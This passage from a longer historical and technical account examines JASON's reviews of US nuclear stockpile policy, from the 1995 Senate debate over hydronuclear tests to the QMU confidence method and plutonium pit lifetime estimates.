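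On August 4 the Senate debated a defense bill that set aside $50 million to prepare for hydronuclear experiments. Senator Jim Exon of Nebraska wanted to remove the money, and several of his allies cited JASON. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada told them that they were relying on an old report, and read aloud from a July 25 version of the new summary. In that passage, the panel said that tests too small to start boosting were "of limited value," but that experiments that do not reach criticality were useful and a treaty should permit them. Kyl read out the same passage and said that these were the experiments under debate.

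They were not, as the panel used the terms. A hydronuclear test has a small nuclear yield, and the panel had dealt with such tests separately. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary called Exon and sent him the full summary. Exon said she was very upset about the slant that senators were putting on the study. He had the summary printed in the Congressional Record and read out the sentence that found no persuasive case for hydronuclear tests. Levin also explained the panel's distinction between the terms. The summary's title page gives that same day as its clearance date.

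Exon also overstated what a letter from Defense Secretary William Perry showed, introducing it as one of two "in full support" of removing the money. Perry wrote that the testing moratorium stood and that the government was reviewing how to keep the stockpile safe and reliable, but he did not mention the $50 million or hydronuclear tests.

Exon lost the vote even though the full summary was published. The Senate kept the money by 56 to 44, according to Spring (1995) in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

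### What the study influenced

The zero-yield ban that Clinton announced on August 11 prohibited even the 4-pound tests. There is little evidence that JASON persuaded the President, although the timing suggests it did.

The study reached senior officials before the decision and addressed the question they were debating. Florick reports that the State and Defense Departments favored a treaty that allowed small tests. The weapons laboratories did too, but the Energy Department's headquarters overruled them and joined the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in supporting a treaty that allowed none. The Energy Department, which had commissioned JASON, therefore had a helpful review during the debate, and its position prevailed. Garwin wrote that September that the technical debate inside the government had led to the decision, but he did not describe how Clinton had reached it.

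Clinton also had reasons unrelated to JASON. In May, 178 countries had made the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent after the nuclear powers promised a comprehensive test ban by 1996. Twenty-four senators had urged Clinton not to weaken the ban. On August 10, France said it would accept a prohibition on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion," and Clinton used almost the same words the next day. Clinton explained that the decision would speed up the negotiations.

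Clinton's safeguards resemble the panel's conditions, especially in supporting stewardship and being ready to withdraw from the treaty. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, because the Energy Department was already planning the stewardship program and withdrawal clauses were standard. The study probably made a zero-yield ban easier to defend. If the panel had found that the warheads needed small tests, Clinton would have had a much harder time overruling the Defense Department and the laboratories.

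### The objections of those who wanted tests

Reid turned against the study a month after quoting it. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1995) for September 5, Reid called it "a political report, not a technical report" with "generally preordained" conclusions. Reid allowed that the panel might have included "an expert or two" and said that some members supported hydronuclear experiments, but that vague wording had hidden the disagreement. Reid nevertheless read out the same passage again as clear support for experiments.

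The remark about expertise was wrong, since the panel included Garwin, three experienced warhead designers and a former Sandia vice president. Reid named none of the supposed dissenters, and Garwin described the conclusions as a consensus. The charge that the outcome was preordained has slightly more support, at least for hydronuclear tests, because most of the panel had taken a public position on them nine months earlier.

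Florick raised a doubt about the sponsor, the Energy Department. The department and its predecessors had argued for 50 years that nuclear tests were indispensable, then reversed themselves when the alternative was a program worth about $70 billion over 20 years. The department's financial interest is a reason to want a reviewer it did not hire, though it doesn't show that the panel was wrong.

Florick also argued that no collection of partial measurements could give as much assurance as a real test. The panel did not really dispute this, and accepted that continuing 500-ton tests could add to confidence. The remaining question was the one Reid asked in September: "how much confidence do we need"? Physicists can estimate how much confidence a kind of test would add, but deciding whether the gain justifies the diplomatic harm is a political judgment. The panel had already made part of that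 judgment by taking the American commitment to nonproliferation as given.

Spring rejected another of the study's assumptions, that the country would need no new warhead designs. Spring also accused the study of hedging because it conceded that small tests had some value and that the United States might have to leave the treaty. Another charge was that Drell had reversed position. In 1990 Drell had chaired a panel for the House Armed Services Committee that, by Spring's account, found tests necessary for a safe and reliable stockpile, and Drell had defended that finding before the Senate in 1992. Spring saw no clear reason for the change. According to a *National Journal* article that Reid described, Drell objected to how the 1995 findings had been represented in the Senate, but this did not answer Spring's criticism, and it is unclear whether Drell ever did.

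The two positions may be compatible, since a new design could need tests even if an old one does not. The passages of the 1990 report that Kyl read to the Senate are about making warheads safer, above all by replacing ordinary high explosive, which can detonate in a fire or a plane crash, with a less sensitive kind. Kyl pointed out that this could mean redesigning a warhead and therefore testing it again. Drell's 1995 panel asked whether existing designs would keep working.

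But a test ban would make those safety improvements harder. Three of the seven designs on Florick's list lacked the less sensitive explosive. The panel called the warheads safe "in the context of explicit military requirements," which does not mean they were as safe as designers could make them.

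## How the laboratories measure confidence and what reviewers made of the method

The 1995 panel judged that every warhead type had an adequate margin. But a margin is adequate only if it is comfortably larger than the possible error in estimating it. In 2001 Los Alamos and Livermore began to develop a method for comparing the two, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which the yearly assessment uses. NNSA asked JASON to review QMU in 2004. The reviewers liked the idea but found that its users did not agree on what it was.

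### Why the laboratories wanted a common measure

In the first years without tests, the laboratories did a great deal of science, but outsiders had trouble seeing how it related to particular warheads. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) recall in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* that many people saw the effort as "a giant sandbox."

Two of the laboratories' associate directors, Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), set out the laboratories' method in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, a paper that had circulated as a draft since 2003. They proposed that experts draw up a "watch list" of the ways a warhead could fail. For each item, the laboratories would estimate the margin and the uncertainty, then divide the margin by the uncertainty. This "confidence ratio" had to exceed 1 "significantly" for every item. GAO pointed out that the paper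 did not define "significantly."

NNSA asked JASON whether QMU was consistent, well defined and broadly understood, and whether the laboratories had a process for making sure they had found enough of the possible failures. It also asked whether QMU would help set budget priorities, and whether scientists who had never seen a nuclear test could use it to make informed decisions. The charge was fairly demanding because the answer to any of these questions could have been no, which was much less true of the 1994 charge that Mello criticized.

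Douglas Eardley, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led the study. Eight of its 19 contributors, including Eardley, had served on the 1995 panel. Los Alamos and Livermore briefed the group, but Sandia did not. The report was unclassified apart from a short appendix, but its title page restricted it to the Defense Department, NNSA and the laboratories. NNSA released the main text in full after a records request and a lengthy review, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON on Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties*.

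### The spark and the cliff

Engineers usually estimate the error in an output by assuming that a small change in an input causes a roughly proportional change in the output. They multiply the error in each input by the output's sensitivity to that input, then combine the results. This works while the output changes smoothly, but fails near a point where a slightly weaker input makes the output collapse.

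Eardley and colleagues use a gasoline engine to explain the problem. Let *x* be the energy of the spark and *R* the energy the burning fuel releases in the cylinder. Someone decides on the smallest acceptable output, *R*ₘᵢₙ. The threshold, *x*ₜₕ, is the spark energy that produces exactly this output.

Around the threshold, *R* falls steeply as the spark gets weaker. The result there is also very sensitive to the temperature and the fuel mixture, and may not be predictable at all. Well above the threshold, the strength of the spark hardly matters, because the fuel burns and releases almost the same energy however strong the spark is. The reviewers call ignition a "gate" because, to a good approximation, the engine either gets through it or doesn't.

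Now suppose that the designers intend a spark of energy *x*₀, and the manufacturer promises that the real spark will fall short of this by no more than *U*, the uncertainty. JASON defines the margin, *M*, as

*M* = *x*₀ − *U* − *x*ₜₕ

This is the distance between the weakest spark the manufacturer allows and the threshold. In practice, *U* must also cover other errors, because nobody knows the curve perfectly and the choice of *R*ₘᵢₙ is somewhat arbitrary.

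The reviewers noted that other people define the margin as *x*₀ − *x*ₜₕ, without subtracting *U*. If an engine has an intended spark of 50 units, a threshold of 20 and an uncertainty of 10 (invented numbers), JASON's definition gives a margin of 20 and a ratio *M*/*U* of 2. The other definition gives a margin of 30 and a ratio of 3 for the same engine. The second ratio is always higher by 1. Goodwin and Juzaitis's rule that the ratio must exceed 1 makes sense if *U* has not been subtracted from the margin. By JASON's definition, any ratio above zero means that the weakest permitted spark will light the fuel.

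### How large the ratio has to be

No single ratio is safe for every purpose. A helicopter engine has to be more reliable than a car engine, and the ratio each needs also depends on how the spark's energy varies. If the energy never differs from its intended value by more than *U*, any positive margin is enough. If the energy follows a bell curve and *U* is one standard deviation, a ratio of 2 by JASON's definition puts the threshold three standard deviations below the intended energy, and the engine fires more than 99.8 percent of the time. If the curve has long tails, meaning that very weak sparks are rare but not extremely rare, the ratio must be much larger.

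The table shows these cases for an engine with a ratio of 2. The long-tailed curve is the reviewers' example, a Lorentzian, which has no standard deviation, so *U* there is half the curve's width at half its height.

| How the spark's energy varies | Misfires if *M* = *x*₀ − *U* − *x*ₜₕ | Misfires if *M* = *x*₀ − *x*ₜₕ |
|---|---|---|
| Never by more than *U* | None | None |
| Bell curve | About 1 in 740 | About 1 in 44 |
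| Long-tailed curve | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 7 |

To reach 99.8 percent with the long-tailed curve, the engine would need a ratio of nearly 160 by JASON's definition. Even then, it would misfire once in 740 firings. Each cylinder of an ordinary car engine fires 1,500 times a minute at 3,000 revolutions a minute, so it would misfire about twice a minute. The reviewers thought 99.8 percent was probably too low for an engine but higher than a weapons system needs.

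A long tail represents the chance that something is broken. An engine's spark, for example, may vary only slightly for years and then fail because the plug is fouled. Engine makers learn about such failures from the many engines that have them. The weapons laboratories have too little data on nuclear components to do this, so they estimate the curve from simulations and expert judgment. They have the least evidence about the tail, which can affect the answer most. The reviewers thought experts could generally tell whether an uncertainty estimate was closer to a 65, 90 or 99 percent confidence level, and insisted that they at least do that.

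Some of the variation may also be impossible to remove. Better experiments can reduce ignorance about materials, and tighter manufacturing can make parts more alike, but some physical processes, like the weather, turn tiny initial differences into large ones. The reviewers did not know how much warheads behaved this way, because the United States had never run a series of identical tests.

### What JASON concluded about the method

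Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" though "currently unfinished." In the briefings, most of the failure modes (the ways a warhead could fail) had ratios between 2 and 10. The reviewers don't specify which definition of margin these figures used, which matters at the low end. At least one component had an unsatisfactory ratio, and this led to a design change that would raise it in exchange for a small and acceptable reduction elsewhere. That change is probably the best evidence in the report that QMU was useful.

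The chair of the JASON study was more cautious in June 2005, telling GAO that the members had found QMU not yet mature enough for them to assess its reliability or usefulness. This is compatible with calling QMU "highly promising", since a method can look promising before anyone can show that it works. But a reader who saw only that phrase would get too favorable an impression.

The reviewers worried most that people meant different things by QMU. Managers at NNSA and the laboratories saw it as a way to set priorities and to show decision makers how the science supported their conclusions. Scientists, designers and engineers agreed that their culture was changing but were unsure what it was becoming. They disagreed about whether statistics were fundamental to QMU. Some feared that it would push aside expert judgment, while others thought it could not work without such judgment. Senior designers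 worried that their younger colleagues trusted simulations too much and neglected the old test data. Some of the younger designers feared an endless search for "impossibly quantitative answers to ill-posed questions."

An advisory council to NNSA had noticed similar confusion in early 2004, during what it called a "friendly review," and had reported some hostility to QMU among designers. Laboratory managers told JASON that the report of hostility was wrong and that people were committed to the method.

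JASON itself saw QMU as a management tool that should connect research to specific problems with specific warheads, while leaving scientists free to choose their techniques and use their judgment. The reviewers did not want statistics at its center, because the past tests were too few and covered too narrow a range of conditions for any one weapon function. They thought resuming tests would not change that. They said of their definition, "It may happen that no one else agrees with our views."

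### What JASON wanted fixed within a year

The report lists seven urgent measures for NNSA, Los Alamos and Livermore:

- Set up a formal process to identify all failure modes and gates, using the same method for every warhead type. It should establish where each cliff is and what could push a warhead toward it.
- Work out how the gates and failure modes affect one another over the whole sequence of operation.
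- Reduce the uncertainty in one important adjustable factor in weapon calculations to less than about 5 percent.
- Build a database on the effects of plutonium aging and use QMU to decide which warheads need action first.
- Have the associate directors write a new and authoritative definition of QMU.
- Use QMU throughout the yearly assessment.
- Put the failures and surprises from past nuclear tests in a searchable database, and train new designers with it.

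The search for failure modes matters most, because the laboratories cannot calculate a ratio for a failure that nobody has thought of, however carefully they measure the others.

The reviewers admitted that QMU could not rule out "unknown unknowns," but they had little patience with arguments based on them, which they saw as a way of stopping anything short of a return to testing. They believed that the designers collectively understood almost everything about the weapons, at least qualitatively, and that the danger would come when the older designers retired. Their impatience is fair, since someone can always imagine an unknown problem, whatever the evidence. Their claim about the designers' understanding is harder to accept, because they gave no public evidence for it.

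Goodwin and Juzaitis took unknown problems more seriously and called them "the most daunting issues." They wanted red teams that could start their own work and follow different lines of inquiry from the design team. The red teams that GAO later studied in the annual assessment had much less power.

The second measure concerns QMU's simplifying assumption that each gate was a separate pass or fail, regardless of how narrowly a warhead had passed the one before. Eardley and colleagues thought this was a sensible start but wanted the laboratories to check it with experiments, or with simulations where experiments weren't possible.

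The reviewers also warned against using the ratios of margin to uncertainty directly to set budgets. A high ratio was not enough reason to stop funding work on a component, because the ratio might be wrong and only people still working on the component would be able to notice. The reviewers wanted enough duplication of expertise for proper peer review, even in areas that looked safe. The laboratories also had to consider margins and uncertainties together, since a change that increases a margin may also make a warhead's behavior harder to predict.

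### Reliability, confidence and the experts' own record

Eardley and colleagues complained that people used "confidence" and "reliability" interchangeably. Scientists may be able to calculate reliability, but confidence is what the Secretary of Energy and the President need from the laboratories, and the reviewers wrote that "it is not a number like M/U." Officials who receive a ratio still have to decide whether to believe the people who calculated it.

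The reviewers therefore tried to estimate how often the experts themselves were wrong. They imagined a member of Congress asking a weapons expert, "Why should we believe what you say?" Their answer was to look at the record. The United States had conducted nearly 1,200 nuclear tests by their count, and before each one the experts had expected a particular result. If *N* is the number of tests that surprised them, because the yield was not what they had predicted or because a device released nuclear energy when it should not have, the rate of expert error is

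*f* = *N* / 1,200

The reviewers estimated *N* at about 24 from informal conversations with people from the weapons laboratories. That makes *f* about 2 percent. They acknowledged that they had not gone through the records to count. They suggested that a historian who was neither a weapons designer nor an NNSA employee could do the count, and that the government could then publish the result.

The reviewers compared this with the Space Shuttle. NASA had once put the chance of a fatal crash at one in 100,000. After two crashes, the actual rate looked more like 1 or 2 in 100, so the estimate had been wrong by a factor of at least 1,000. The reviewers blamed experts who had chosen to ignore risks they knew about. If someone had instead used the general record of space launches, the estimate might have been as high as 10 percent, which would have been too pessimistic, but only by a factor of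 5 to 10.

This is a good argument for looking at track records. A crude figure that ignored all the engineering would have been far more accurate than NASA's own. Outsiders can also use track records, because counting surprises requires much less secret information than checking a simulation.

The 2 percent figure itself deserves less trust because it depends on the memories of people with a stake in the answer. If they had forgotten half the surprises, the true rate would be 4 percent. The experts' task has also changed. During the testing era, they predicted the results of explosions and soon learned whether they were right. Now they judge aging warheads and get no such feedback.

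The reviewers thought 2 percent was probably too high for the current stockpile, because the laboratories had tested and analyzed modern warheads more carefully than earlier ones. They also noted that the laboratories had deliberately used some tests to explore areas of uncertainty, where surprises are more likely. These adjustments are reasonable, but the reviewers acknowledged that a skeptical member of Congress need not accept them. They argued that even 2 percent should be acceptable, since it was smaller than the uncertainty in the systems that command and deliver the weapons.

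### GAO's audit and NNSA's reply

GAO published its own study of QMU in February 2006 and relied heavily on JASON's. It found that Los Alamos and Livermore agreed on the basic principles but calculated and combined uncertainties differently.

Livermore started from possible failures, while Los Alamos started from the stages of a working explosion and asked what each stage required. Livermore officials showed GAO how they had combined several uncertainties into one for an important failure mode, but admitted that their method had limited scientific support. They were willing to reduce the result to a single confidence ratio. Los Alamos officials preferred not to, partly because they feared the Defense Department would think QMU was more formal than it was. Their caution seems justified, given how much a ratio depends on its definitions.

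Sandia was largely absent from the work on QMU. Livermore officials told GAO that Sandia had chosen not to take part, while Sandia officials said that Los Alamos and Livermore had left them out. Those two laboratories thought that Sandia could test its components often enough to use ordinary statistics. Sandia replied that it could not afford enough tests for that, and that it had long used its own version of QMU.

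GAO also found that NNSA could not document how it measured progress on QMU. NNSA had reported that QMU was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004 and would be 100 percent complete in 2010. One official conceded that the percentages were not very meaningful and said NNSA used them because the White House budget office required some targets in that form.

GAO recommended that the three laboratories agree on a written technical description of QMU and meet regularly to discuss it. It also wanted NNSA to adopt a single plan with clear milestones, yearly technical reviews and measurable targets for each laboratory.

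In a reply dated January 10, 2006, NNSA accepted that it needed better planning but rejected much of the rest. It said that it had already implemented QMU and that the laboratory directors based their yearly recommendations on it. NNSA also said that Los Alamos and Livermore had a "common enough" agreement, and that their differences were an advantage because scientists trust a result more when different methods lead to it. It accused GAO of misreading Livermore's method. Livermore combined uncertainties within one failure mode but never merged the ratios for different failure modes into one figure for a whole warhead. Such a figure would mislead, because a large margin for one failure mode generally cannot make up for a small margin for another. GAO's final report describes Livermore's method as NNSA did.

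NNSA was right that independent methods can strengthen a conclusion, but they do so only if both laboratories apply their methods to the same problem and compare the answers. In GAO's examples, Livermore assessed one warhead type and Los Alamos another.

NNSA also declined to commit to yearly reviews of QMU, preferring occasional ones such as JASON's. This left the agency to decide when JASON would next review the method. It cited these occasional reviews as evidence of "steady and rapid progress," although JASON's chair had told GAO that the method was too immature to assess.

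### The National Research Council's evaluation

Congress asked for another opinion on QMU in 2006, partly to learn whether the method could help certify a proposed new warhead without a nuclear test. The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, did the review. Its committee visited all three laboratories in August and September 2007 and had access to classified material, according to the National Academies.

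Five of the 17 committee members listed in the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009), including Eardley, had contributed to JASON's study, and all five had also been on the 1995 panel. Another contributor to the JASON study, Raymond Jeanloz, reviewed the committee's draft. Given this overlap, it is not surprising that the two groups reached similar overall verdicts, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had been separate.

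The National Research Council called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. But the committee stressed that QMU could not certify a warhead by itself. Experienced designers would still have to interpret the results, along with inspections, experiments and old test data.

Some of the confusion that JASON and GAO had described remained. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, a chapter of the evaluation, records that Livermore and Sandia took *U* to be one standard deviation and Los Alamos took it to be two. For the same engine and the same measure of margin, Livermore would therefore report twice the ratio that Los Alamos would. The two laboratories also defined one of the most important thresholds differently. The committee called such inconsistencies unnecessary and wanted common definitions.

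It was more tolerant of differences in method, which it thought could lead to better practice. But it had not seen "an organized attempt to compare them" at any laboratory. This weakens NNSA's claim that having two approaches gave the country a stronger check.

Progress on JASON's urgent list had been slow. NNSA and the laboratories were each still drafting guidance on QMU. Livermore had issued a version of Goodwin and Juzaitis's paper in August 2006, but it was too outdated to substitute for that guidance and still listed a workshop as planned for "later in FY03." According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the laboratories' yearly assessment for 2007 explicitly applied QMU to only one measure of performance for each warhead type, the one they assumed to be most important. A Sandia representative told the committee that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized."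 The list of gates was also incomplete, so the formal search JASON had wanted in 2005 was unfinished.

The committee was more critical than JASON of the computer models behind the ratios. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the evaluation's main chapter, explains that the laboratories estimated uncertainty largely by varying the inputs to their codes and measuring how much the output changed. This shows how sensitive the code is to its inputs, but a real warhead may respond differently if the code leaves out some of the physics. In the briefings, the laboratories had also assumed that every input value within a chosen range was equally likely, and this assumption partly determined the shape of the resulting curve, including its tails.

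The committee also warned that a single percentage can hide two different situations. Its example used imaginary devices, but the same is true of engines. Suppose one factory works carelessly, and 10 percent of its engines don't start. Another factory makes engines that are all identical, but its engineers are unsure about a property of the metal, and there is a 10 percent chance that none of them will start. Both factories could advertise that an engine has a 90 percent chance of starting. A customer who buys two engines from the careless factory has a 99 percent chance that at least one will start, while a customer of the other factory has only a 90 percent chance, however many engines he buys.

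The distinction also weakens JASON's argument that a 2 percent rate of expert error is acceptable. A fault in one missile may affect only that missile, but a mistake about a design affects every warhead of that design. Two bad warheads in a hundred would be a minor problem for the military. A 2 percent chance of losing an entire type is more serious, even if the average number of failures is the same. The committee recommended that the laboratories consider presenting the two kinds of uncertainty separately, as nuclear reactor safety specialists do.

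Some people had suggested adding assessments that were as independent of the laboratories as possible. The committee thought outsiders could review the laboratories' approach and suggest alternatives but could not analyze the results themselves, because most of the necessary expertise was inside the weapons community. It preferred that the laboratories check one another with different codes and methods. JASON's study fits the committee's description of what outsiders could do fairly well. Its members could see that the laboratories disagreed about QMU and had no complete list of failure modes, but the ratios of 2 to 10 came from the laboratories.

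QMU remained in use despite these criticisms and became part of the standard argument for forgoing nuclear tests. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that the United States could maintain its warheads without nuclear explosions if it met several conditions, including an adequate ratio of margin to uncertainty.

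## How long plutonium pits last

An important use of QMU is estimating how long plutonium pits last. JASON has reviewed the weapons laboratories' work on this three times. In 2006 it judged that most types of primary would last more than a century before plutonium aging became a problem. In 2019 it complained that research had fallen behind, and in 2026 it found that the plutonium was aging slowly. None of the reviews found an existing problem with the warheads.

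How long pits last became a pressing question because the United States stopped making them in quantity in 1989, when the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado shut down. Nearly all the pits in the stockpile date from 1978 to 1989, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020). While new warheads kept replacing old ones, officials had little reason to find out how long a pit would last and assumed 45 to 60 years, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal*. If the lower figure had been right, the oldest pits would have started to expire in about 2023.

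### Why plutonium changes with age

Plutonium slowly damages itself as it decays. About one atom in 30,000 decays each year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. Each decaying atom emits an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and turns into uranium. The two fly apart and knock other atoms out of position.

Only about one plutonium atom in 300 decays in a century, so the metal's composition changes very little. Its structure is disrupted much more, because each decay displaces thousands of atoms. *Plutonium at 150 years* (Heller, 2012), an article from Livermore, reports that each plutonium atom is displaced once every ten years on average.

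About 90 percent of the displaced atoms return to a normal position in the crystal within a fraction of a second. The rest leave gaps in the crystal or end up wedged between other atoms. The alpha particles pick up electrons, become helium atoms and gradually collect in tiny bubbles.

Scientists worried most about a sudden change. Some metals in nuclear reactors withstand radiation for a long time and then start to swell as empty pockets form inside them. Radiation damage might also change plutonium into a denser, more brittle crystal form. In either case, a pit could appear sound for decades and then deteriorate quickly, so its good condition so far would not rule out trouble later.

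### What "lifetime" means

Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, the public summary of JASON's 2006 review, define a pit's lifetime, *T*, as the age at which uncertainty catches up with margin:

*M*(*T*) = *U*(*T*)

As a pit ages, the primary's margin may shrink. The uncertainty grows too, because nobody knows exactly how fast the margin is shrinking. The yearly assessment requires *M* to exceed *U*, so the lifetime ends when the two are equal, even if the primary would in fact still work. (The margin here appears to be the plain distance from failure, without the subtraction that JASON had preferred in 2005.)

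The reviewers' simple model needs four numbers: the margin and uncertainty at the start, the margin lost each year, and the possible error in that yearly loss. Take an imaginary device with invented numbers. Its margin starts at 30 units and its uncertainty at 10. It loses 0.1 units of margin a year, and this rate could be wrong by 0.05. If the errors simply add up, the lifetime is the solution of

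30 − 0.1*T* = 10 + 0.05*T*

which is about 133 years. The table compares this device with one that ages in exactly the same way but starts with a margin of 12.

| Assumption about errors | Lifetime if the margin starts at 30 | Lifetime if the margin starts at 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors add up | 133 years | 13 years |
| Errors are independent and partly cancel | 169 years | 20 years |
| Errors add up, and the starting uncertainty is 11 instead of 10 | 127 years | 7 years |

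One extra unit of starting uncertainty shortens the first lifetime by 5 percent and the second by half. Hemley and colleagues warned of the same sensitivity in real weapons with low margins. For these weapons, the lifetime estimate depends heavily on how analysts handle error, so a single figure can mislead.

Under this definition, two warheads with identical plutonium can have very different lifetimes. A lifetime can also get longer without any change in the metal if the laboratories add margin or reduce the uncertainty. A published lifetime therefore depends partly on how much scientists know. It is usually a minimum, the age up to which the laboratories can justify relying on the pit, rather than the age at which they expect it to fail.

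### The 2006 review

Los Alamos and Livermore began a large study of pit aging in 1997. NNSA told them to estimate lifetimes for the main types of pit by September 30, 2006, and their estimates could affect plans for a new pit factory. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2005, Congress required JASON to review the work, according to NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006).

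JASON had started work before the act passed. The two laboratories briefed it in July 2004 and again in January 2005. In January 2006 JASON reviewed how the laboratories were using records of old nuclear tests, and in April it held another meeting about the statistics. In June the laboratories explained their procedures and presented most of their lifetime estimates for particular weapons.

The summary lists thirteen JASON members as authors. Six of them, including Drell, had been on the 1995 panel, but none of that panel's four veterans of the weapons laboratories took part.

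NNSA asked six questions, which in shortened form were:

1. Have the laboratories identified the properties of plutonium that matter most to a primary, and can their research measure or limit the uncertainties?
2. Will the research give a reasonably complete and sound picture of how aging changes those properties?
3. Is the work on artificially aged plutonium sound, and does such plutonium really resemble plutonium that has aged naturally?
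4. Will the theoretical models and simulations produce useful information in time?
5. Have the laboratories provided a "scientifically valid and defensible pit lifetime" for each weapon they analyzed?
6. Where is more work needed?

JASON answered the first four questions in earlier classified reports, mostly with a yes, though it recommended several changes in the details. The final report dealt mainly with the last two.

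The fifth question suited an outside reviewer particularly well because it called for a verdict on a specific claim by the laboratories, which JASON could have rejected. The repeated briefings also helped, because they gave the laboratories time to act on criticism and let the members return to weak points. The drawback is that by 2006 the members were judging a program they had been helping to shape for two years.

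### The evidence on aging

The laboratories used old test records, naturally aged samples, artificially aged samples and simulations.

The United States had exploded pits of various ages in nuclear tests. The measurements were often remarkably precise, though their accuracy varied over the years. JASON concluded that the laboratories had learned all they could about aging from these records, and it found no evidence in them that aging would harm the stockpile's primaries within a century. But GAO pointed out in 2024 that the pits now in service are older than any in the tests.

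The laboratories also studied plutonium from pits that were 15 to 44 years old. To learn how older plutonium would behave, they made samples that aged faster by mixing in a form of plutonium that decays more quickly. They kept these samples warmer so that self-repair would speed up as well. By 2006 the samples had reached the equivalent of 65 years of aging. According to Heller, neither the natural nor the artificial samples showed significant changes in important properties such as density and strength.

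Finally, the laboratories simulated how a primary would perform as the properties of its plutonium changed. The simulations had to connect results from old nuclear tests of fairly young pits with data from the oldest plutonium, which existed only as samples.

JASON was most confident about the change in composition, which physicists can calculate from known decay rates. This change alone would imply a pit lifetime of several hundred to more than a thousand years, depending on the margin. The members were nearly as reassuring about swelling, because they found no sign of it in any sample and theory suggested that it would not happen in this form of plutonium.

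The plutonium's strength was the least certain property. The laboratories had measured it in slow tests under ordinary conditions, but an implosion is extremely fast, and JASON thought it unclear what the measurements meant for a primary. It praised the laboratories for estimating the effect conservatively, but warned that they had not yet accounted for potentially larger effects that might work in the opposite direction.

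### Two verdicts, 85 years and 100 years

NNSA announced the results on November 29, 2006. The laboratories had found that the majority of pits, for most nuclear weapons, had minimum lifetimes of at least 85 years. JASON had concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" with respect to plutonium aging. For the types with minimum lifetimes of 100 years or less, there were clear ways to add margin, which the laboratories had proposed or were already using.

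The two figures are compatible, because a pit that lasts more than 100 years also lasts at least 85. Still, it is surprising that the reviewers gave the higher number, since their evidence came from the laboratories. Hemley and colleagues even recommended that the laboratories' own report give a minimum lifetime of more than 100 years for most pit types. Neither NNSA's announcement nor JASON's summary explains the difference. The laboratories may have used a more cautious cutoff or described a larger share of the pits.

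People soon confused the two verdicts. At a Senate hearing in March 2012, Dianne Feinstein asked the head of NNSA, Thomas D'Agostino, about JASON's figure. D'Agostino referred to "the original 100 years calculation that we did" and said JASON had validated it, according to a transcript quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group (2012), which Mello directs. NNSA had announced the laboratories' figure as 85 years.

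A pit made in 1978 will be 85 years old in 2063 and 100 in 2078, so under the higher figure the government has 15 more years to decide whether to replace it. Both figures are well above the old assumption of 45 to 60 years.

NNSA has since emphasized the limits of the review. A spokesperson told the magazine Physics Today, for an article titled *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, that JASON had "validated the framework used for evaluating pit lifetimes" but that its estimates covered most, but not all, types of weapon. This is accurate, but JASON had also said that the remaining types had a clear remedy.

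### What JASON accepted and what it wanted checked

Hemley and colleagues accepted that the laboratories' general method was scientifically valid and that plutonium aging gave no reason for near-term concern about safety or reliability. They considered aging "secondary to the issue of managing margins" because a weapon with a large margin would still have one after 100 years.

JASON most urgently recommended that the laboratories finish, within weeks, a peer review of the lifetime estimates for several weapons with low margins. The laboratories had largely finished it when the summary came out in January 2007. JASON also wanted them to calculate and report separately how much each physical effect contributed to a lifetime, so that a reader could see whether a short lifetime came from the plutonium or from a margin that had been small from the beginning.

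Another recommendation was to keep aging the artificial samples until they had the equivalent of several centuries of damage. Once the samples were older than any pit would get in service, the laboratories could estimate a pit's condition by interpolating between measurements, which is much safer than extrapolating beyond them. Very old samples might also show which problem would appear first, so inspectors would know what to look for in the stockpile.

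These were sensible requests, but in the same report the members told NNSA that future work would probably require a "much less" intense effort than the previous three to five years had. A manager looking for savings could easily have remembered only that prediction.

### The dispute over Livermore's 150-year samples

Livermore did keep its samples, and in December 2012 Heller reported that the artificially aged ones had reached the equivalent of 150 years and the naturally aged ones were 50 years old. Both were expanding very slightly, but the feared swelling had not appeared. The metal had become stronger and more brittle, and the helium bubbles had stopped growing while still tiny. Pat Allen, who led the study, said there were "no alarming trends" but that the tests had to continue in case of surprises.

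Allen also thought the country could save tens of billions of dollars in the near term by not building a large pit factory, as long as it kept some ability to make pits. Heller added that most of the tests so far had used plutonium from Rocky Flats. A new factory would probably use a different process, so scientists might have to study new pits to learn whether they aged as well as the old ones.

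The Los Alamos Study Group, which opposed a proposed plutonium building at Los Alamos, publicized the article under a headline that called the plutonium in pits "Stable to 150 Years." Within a week, Los Alamos National Laboratory circulated a rebuttal, arguing that the lifetime of plutonium and the lifetime of a pit were "two different things entirely." Livermore had tested small samples, not pits or whole primaries. The article covered only some possible aging effects, under ordinary conditions, and the results had not yet been peer reviewed.

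Los Alamos objected to the conclusions outsiders drew from the measurements but did not question the measurements, according to NW&M Monitor's *Los Alamos Says Pu Study Doesn’t Negate Need for Pit Manufacturing*. Philip Coyle, a former White House science official, had said that people who knew of the results might have argued for delaying the building even longer.

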